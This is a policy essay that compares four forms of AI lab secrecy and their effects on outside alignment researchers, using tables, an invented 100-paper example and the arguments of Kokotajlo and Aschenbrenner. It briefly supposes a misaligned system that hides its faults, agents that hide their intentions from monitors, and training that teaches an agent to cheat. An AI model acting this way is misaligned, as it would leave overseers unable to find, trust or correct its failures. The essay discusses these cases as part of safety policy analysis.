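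In September 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities after concluding that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get those capabilities. Outside researchers who aren't in that group can still study how often Astra flatters its users, but they can't measure how good it is at breaking into computer systems. A rule that covered the whole model would block both studies. Labs already apply such a rule to each new model in the months between building and releasing it.

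The nearest precedent for staff silence is less clear. OpenAI has no known rule against talking to outsiders, and it says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organizations. But Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers it fired in fall 2026, described a stricter practice. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations.

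In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied in a statement that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

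Even if OpenAI is right, its other employees don't know which messages to METR were unacceptable. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, without learning why. A cautious employee who believed her would stop answering outsiders' questions, even those the written policy allowed.

OpenAI has also set some written limits on conversation. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's embedded team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, Boise State Public Radio reported. Such an employee couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and some would prefer to say nothing.

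State clearance has a much older precedent. Aschenbrenner writes that around 1939, Edward Teller and other physicists tried to persuade Niels Bohr that they should keep researching nuclear fission but stop publishing the results, so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them. Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the fall of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements showing that graphite could work as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to help sustain a chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly kept the results to himself after repeated appeals from Leo Szilard.

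Nuclear scientists withheld their own results at first, and the state took over later. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated all data about making atomic weapons as restricted unless the government decided that publication was safe. Because the restriction depended on the data's subject, a physicist who had never worked for the government could in principle produce restricted data at a university.

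No comparable American law covers AI, but some people have proposed parts of one. Aschenbrenner wants research staff to hold security clearances and work in secure rooms, with strict limits on what each team knows, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how a government-backed program could work, following a call for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and lab executives, and concludes that such a project would be difficult to set up and secure.

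### Six researchers under each form

The table shows the likely effect of each form on six kinds of researcher, assuming that nobody makes exceptions for them.

| | Withheld results | Restricted models | Staff silence | State clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee | Keeps working, with fewer lab papers to build on | Keeps the money but can't study the newest models | Keeps the money but loses advice from lab staff | Can study only models outside the rules, and the grant may end |
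| Fellow | Can finish the project, but the lab may hold back the paper | Loses the newest models along with other customers | Loses the mentor, which effectively ends the fellowship | Can't start without a clearance |
| Holder of API credits | Notices little | Can spend the credits only on weaker models | Notices little | Loses the lab's strongest models |
| Dual-affiliated professor | Keeps access but can't publish the lab work | Keeps access, but the university's students don't | Can't discuss the lab work at the university | Needs a clearance and may have to give up one post |
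| Embedded evaluator | Keeps access but may lose the right to publish | Keeps access | Loses interviews and has to rely on documents | Needs a clearance and may report only to the government |
| Joint author | Can't publish results from internal systems | Loses the newest public models, but keeps any internal access | Loses the lab co-author | Needs a clearance, as does the lab co-author |

Fellows have some of the closest ties to a lab but very little protection. A lab that vetted its users might let a fellow in if a mentor vouched for them. But a mentor couldn't get around a ban on discussing research, because the ban would apply to the mentor too.

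Fellows would find it especially hard to get a clearance. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and about half of MATS's fellows are international. Background checks can also take months, while Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. A lab could still pay fellows who lacked clearances, but they would have nothing useful to do there.

People who hold only API credits have the weakest ties to a lab, yet they would hardly be affected if it withheld results and its staff stopped talking to outsiders. They would miss the lab's papers, but they could continue their own experiments because they depend on a product and not on anyone's cooperation.

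A lab could let an embedded evaluator keep its access but impose a rule that ruined the evaluator's value to the public. Anthropic, for example, could move METR from the highest of its three tiers to the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish. People would notice that change because Anthropic has announced METR's terms. A lab could much more easily start a new evaluator on the lowest tier and leave it there.

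A professor with posts at both a university and a lab would keep more access than most, but could tell his doctoral students even less than the lab's confidentiality rules already allow. The university might question what it gained from the arrangement.

### An example with 100 papers

To show how the forms of secrecy differ, suppose researchers write 100 alignment papers in a year. This number is invented.

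Lab staff alone write 25 of the papers. Lab staff and outsiders write another 30 together, 20 using the lab's internal systems and 10 using only the public API. A further 15 have no lab author but are supported by lab money or lab mentors. The last 30 have no tie to a lab. Outsiders therefore write or co-write 75 papers, and the table shows how many of these each form of secrecy would disrupt.

| Papers with outside authors | Number | Withheld results | Restricted models | Staff silence | State clearance |
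|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, using internal systems | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint, using the public API | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab money or mentor, using the public API | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab money or mentor, using open-weight models | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No tie, using the public API | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| No tie, using open-weight models | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 20 | 35 | 45 | 60 |

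The totals depend on four assumptions:

- A lab that withholds results blocks every joint paper based on its internal systems and allows the others.
- Every project that uses the public API needs the strongest models, no outside author passes the vetting, and lab co-authors don't run the experiments for them.
- Staff silence stops all joint work and everything that a lab funds or mentors. This is harsh on grantees, some of whom rarely speak to their funder.
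- State clearance covers the labs' models and staff, and no outsider gets one. It doesn't cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

In this example, a tie to a lab makes a researcher more vulnerable. Staff silence disrupts all 45 papers that have a lab author or lab support, and none of the 30 that don't. State clearance also disrupts all 45, but only half of the 30. Only researchers who study open-weight models and have never needed anything from a lab keep working under every rule.

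Labs could also shut out as many people as a government could, without any new law. If they restricted their models and silenced their staff at the same time, they would disrupt the same 60 papers as state clearance. The main difference would be how long the rules lasted, since a company can drop its rule when a new chief executive arrives or when a competitor attracts good researchers by being more open. A law would apply to every lab at once and be harder to undo.

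These counts depend heavily on the assumption that API projects need the strongest models. If 60% of those projects could use an older or open-weight model with little loss, restricting models would disrupt 14 papers instead of 35, making it the mildest form of secrecy rather than the second mildest. Withheld results and staff silence would disrupt as many papers as before, because a different model can't replace a lab's internal records or a mentor. State clearance would disrupt 51, because switching models would help only the 15 untied API projects, and nine of them could do it.

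The sixty percent figure could be too high or too low. A researcher who studies why models flatter people can probably use last year's model, but one who studies whether the newest agents hide their intentions from their monitors probably can't. The second project may be more important, but counting papers gives both equal weight.

The count also leaves out what outsiders could no longer read. If labs withheld their 25 staff-only papers as well as the 20 joint ones, only 55 of the 100 would appear, and 45 of those would have no lab author. The share without a lab author would rise from 45% to 82%. Paper counts would therefore overstate outsiders' importance just when outsiders could no longer see what the labs were finding.

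### The argument that secrecy leaves alignment to a few insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in a 2025 AI Futures Project essay on training AGI in secret. He worries that only a few dozen people would check the system's alignment. He expects an equally small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials to read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which fixes cost too much.

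Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is safe. Such a system might hide its faults, so its developers couldn't count on finding and repairing them later. If they trusted it with wide permissions, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic.

He doesn't expect the government to correct this. He argues that a company's leaders would have good reason to tell the president early, because a president who already knew the secret would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House lacks the technical expertise to judge a safety argument, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak. Telling the government would therefore let in a few officials but probably exclude most of the scientists who could advise them.

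Kokotajlo used to think that openness would cause a race, which the developer most willing to cut corners on safety would win. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out what American labs are doing no matter how much the American public knows. The Manhattan Project, he points out, stayed secret from Congress, which was supposed to oversee it, but not from the Soviet Union.

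The Manhattan Project analogy is weaker for competing companies. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, and one American lab probably doesn't spy on another to that extent. Publishing a lab's methods might help a domestic competitor that would otherwise have stayed a year behind. Kokotajlo proposes selective openness, in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and scientists can study them and criticize the company's safety case (its written argument that the system is safe), while the weights stay secure. He also wants companies to let employees comment publicly on the safety case without prior approval.

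Several hundred MATS alumni work in AI safety, and the UK's Alignment Project attracted about 800 applications, so most of the ten thousand outside researchers in his proposal would be new to alignment. Plenty of people want to try, since Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications for API credits in a single week. They would see only a model's outputs and actions. They could still help find misbehavior, because more people would be trying more things, but they could help much less with explaining how it arose in training.

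### The case for locking the labs down

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy is partly about safety. He wants labs to protect their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the models. He estimates that these breakthroughs could be worth as much to a rival as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could use the copy to improve its own systems and erase the American lead.

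He thinks this lead would allow time for caution. A country that is one or two years ahead can spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical moment, which a country only one or two months ahead can't do. Stolen weights would also let a terrorist group or a hostile state run a model without any of its safeguards. On this view, a lab that leaves its secrets unprotected to help outside researchers could lose the time in which their research would matter.

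Aschenbrenner's best historical example is Fermi's graphite research. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had kept his own results secret, so the German scientists could not check Bothe's figure against them. They chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake.

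This example can also be used against him. The German project suffered because one wrong measurement went unchallenged. If an American lab mistakenly concluded that its newest model was aligned, and nobody outside could repeat the test, the lab would be in Bothe's position. Secrecy keeps a rival from correcting its errors, but it also hides a lab's own errors from outsiders who might catch them. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on which errors are more dangerous, and in alignment the lab's own errors might be more dangerous.

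Aschenbrenner says very little about outside researchers. He calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to progress at the frontier, but he means progress in making models more capable. Judging by the available counts, outsiders seem to write most published safety papers, so the remark doesn't carry over to alignment. He also expects that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. That may be right for a training method, but few people would claim that dozens are enough to find everything wrong with the resulting model.

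The two former colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Most outside safety research needs neither the weights nor the training recipe, and researchers don't receive either when they send prompts to a monitored API. A lab could adopt most of Aschenbrenner's security measures and still let ten thousand people test its unreleased models. API access also has risks, as the MATS fellows showed when they recovered hidden reasoning that companies thought they had encrypted, but a lab can fix that kind of leak, unlike a theft of weights.

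Secrecy conflicts with outside safety research when the research requires the protected material. Interpretability researchers need to see the newest model's internals to study it, and anyone investigating why training taught an agent to cheat needs to see the training. According to Reuters, a person familiar with past dealings said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes and redactions. Better API access wouldn't settle those disputes.

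Heavy security would also slow down researchers inside the labs. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum essay, predicts that security good enough to stop a determined state would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research. Aschenbrenner argues that each lab avoids security measures that would slow it by, say, 10% because its competitors wouldn't adopt them, but that the country would be better off accepting the slowdown to protect its secrets. The 10% is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real slowdown. If insiders slowed down and outsiders lost access, alignment research could suffer more than other AI research because it depends more on outsiders.

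*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, argues that his framing of AI as mainly a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry it is supposed to describe. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied why countries failed to eliminate plausible threats to human existence in the twentieth century and blamed a habit of putting national defense ahead of humanity's safety. The objection applies most directly to state clearance, because a government that classified alignment research would find it harder to share the results with China, even though it would want Chinese labs to build safe systems too.

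In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but it is hard to tell whether he was right because successful espionage leaves little public evidence.

### Admitting chosen outsiders

Labs might reply that they can keep their secrets and admit a few trusted outsiders who check their work and tell the public what they find. Anthropic justifies its embedded evaluators this way. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it aims for its evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

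This is a good reply to the worry that nobody checks the labs' claims, but a weaker reply to Kokotajlo, because so few people are involved. METR and Apollo each have a team of six. If all seven evaluation teams the two labs have announced were that size, they would add about 40 people. That might double the few dozen insiders Kokotajlo worries about, but the total would still be far fewer than ten thousand.

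Evaluators also do a different job from most outside researchers, which is to test whether a company's claims are true. A professor who invents a better way of reading a model's internals, or a doctoral student who finds that a standard training method makes models dishonest, isn't evaluating a company and wouldn't be given a place inside one. Embedded evaluators can replace some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes, but very little of the research.

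For now, the labs choose which outsiders get access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what is investigated, or let it set different terms for each organization. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' published terms support most of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

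A lab's choice of evaluators can matter even if it doesn't pick friendly ones. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, though METR sets its own priorities within that run. An independent body would probably have picked the same run, since it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. OpenAI also chose Goodfire, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had earlier considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence. Even so, an independent body might have hesitated to appoint an evaluator that the lab had recently tried to acquire.

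Under state clearance, the government would choose the outside researchers. Officials have no commercial reason to protect a lab from criticism, but they would judge candidates mainly by the risk of leaks, and many of the people who know most about alignment would be rejected for their nationality alone. The Alignment Project's applicants came from 42 countries. A government that had invested heavily in its leading lab, or relied on it for defense, might not want to hear bad news about it either.

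The most promising arrangement would probably split the decision between the lab and an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or a fund that several donors support. The outside body would pick the people and the questions. The lab could object to a person only on stated grounds, and the outside body would publish how often the lab objected. OpenAI's terms with Transluce contain part of this. OpenAI says it screens Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the published terms don't mention reporting which staff members OpenAI rejects.

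Labs could apply the same idea to ordinary research and vet outsiders for access to restricted models, but they might favor people they already know. In the example of 100 papers, if a lab approved every outsider with a lab co-author, grant or mentor and nobody else, restricted models would disrupt 15 papers instead of 35. The lab could fairly say that it had admitted most of the researchers who applied, but all 15 disrupted papers would be by people with no tie to a lab, who are best placed to criticize the labs.
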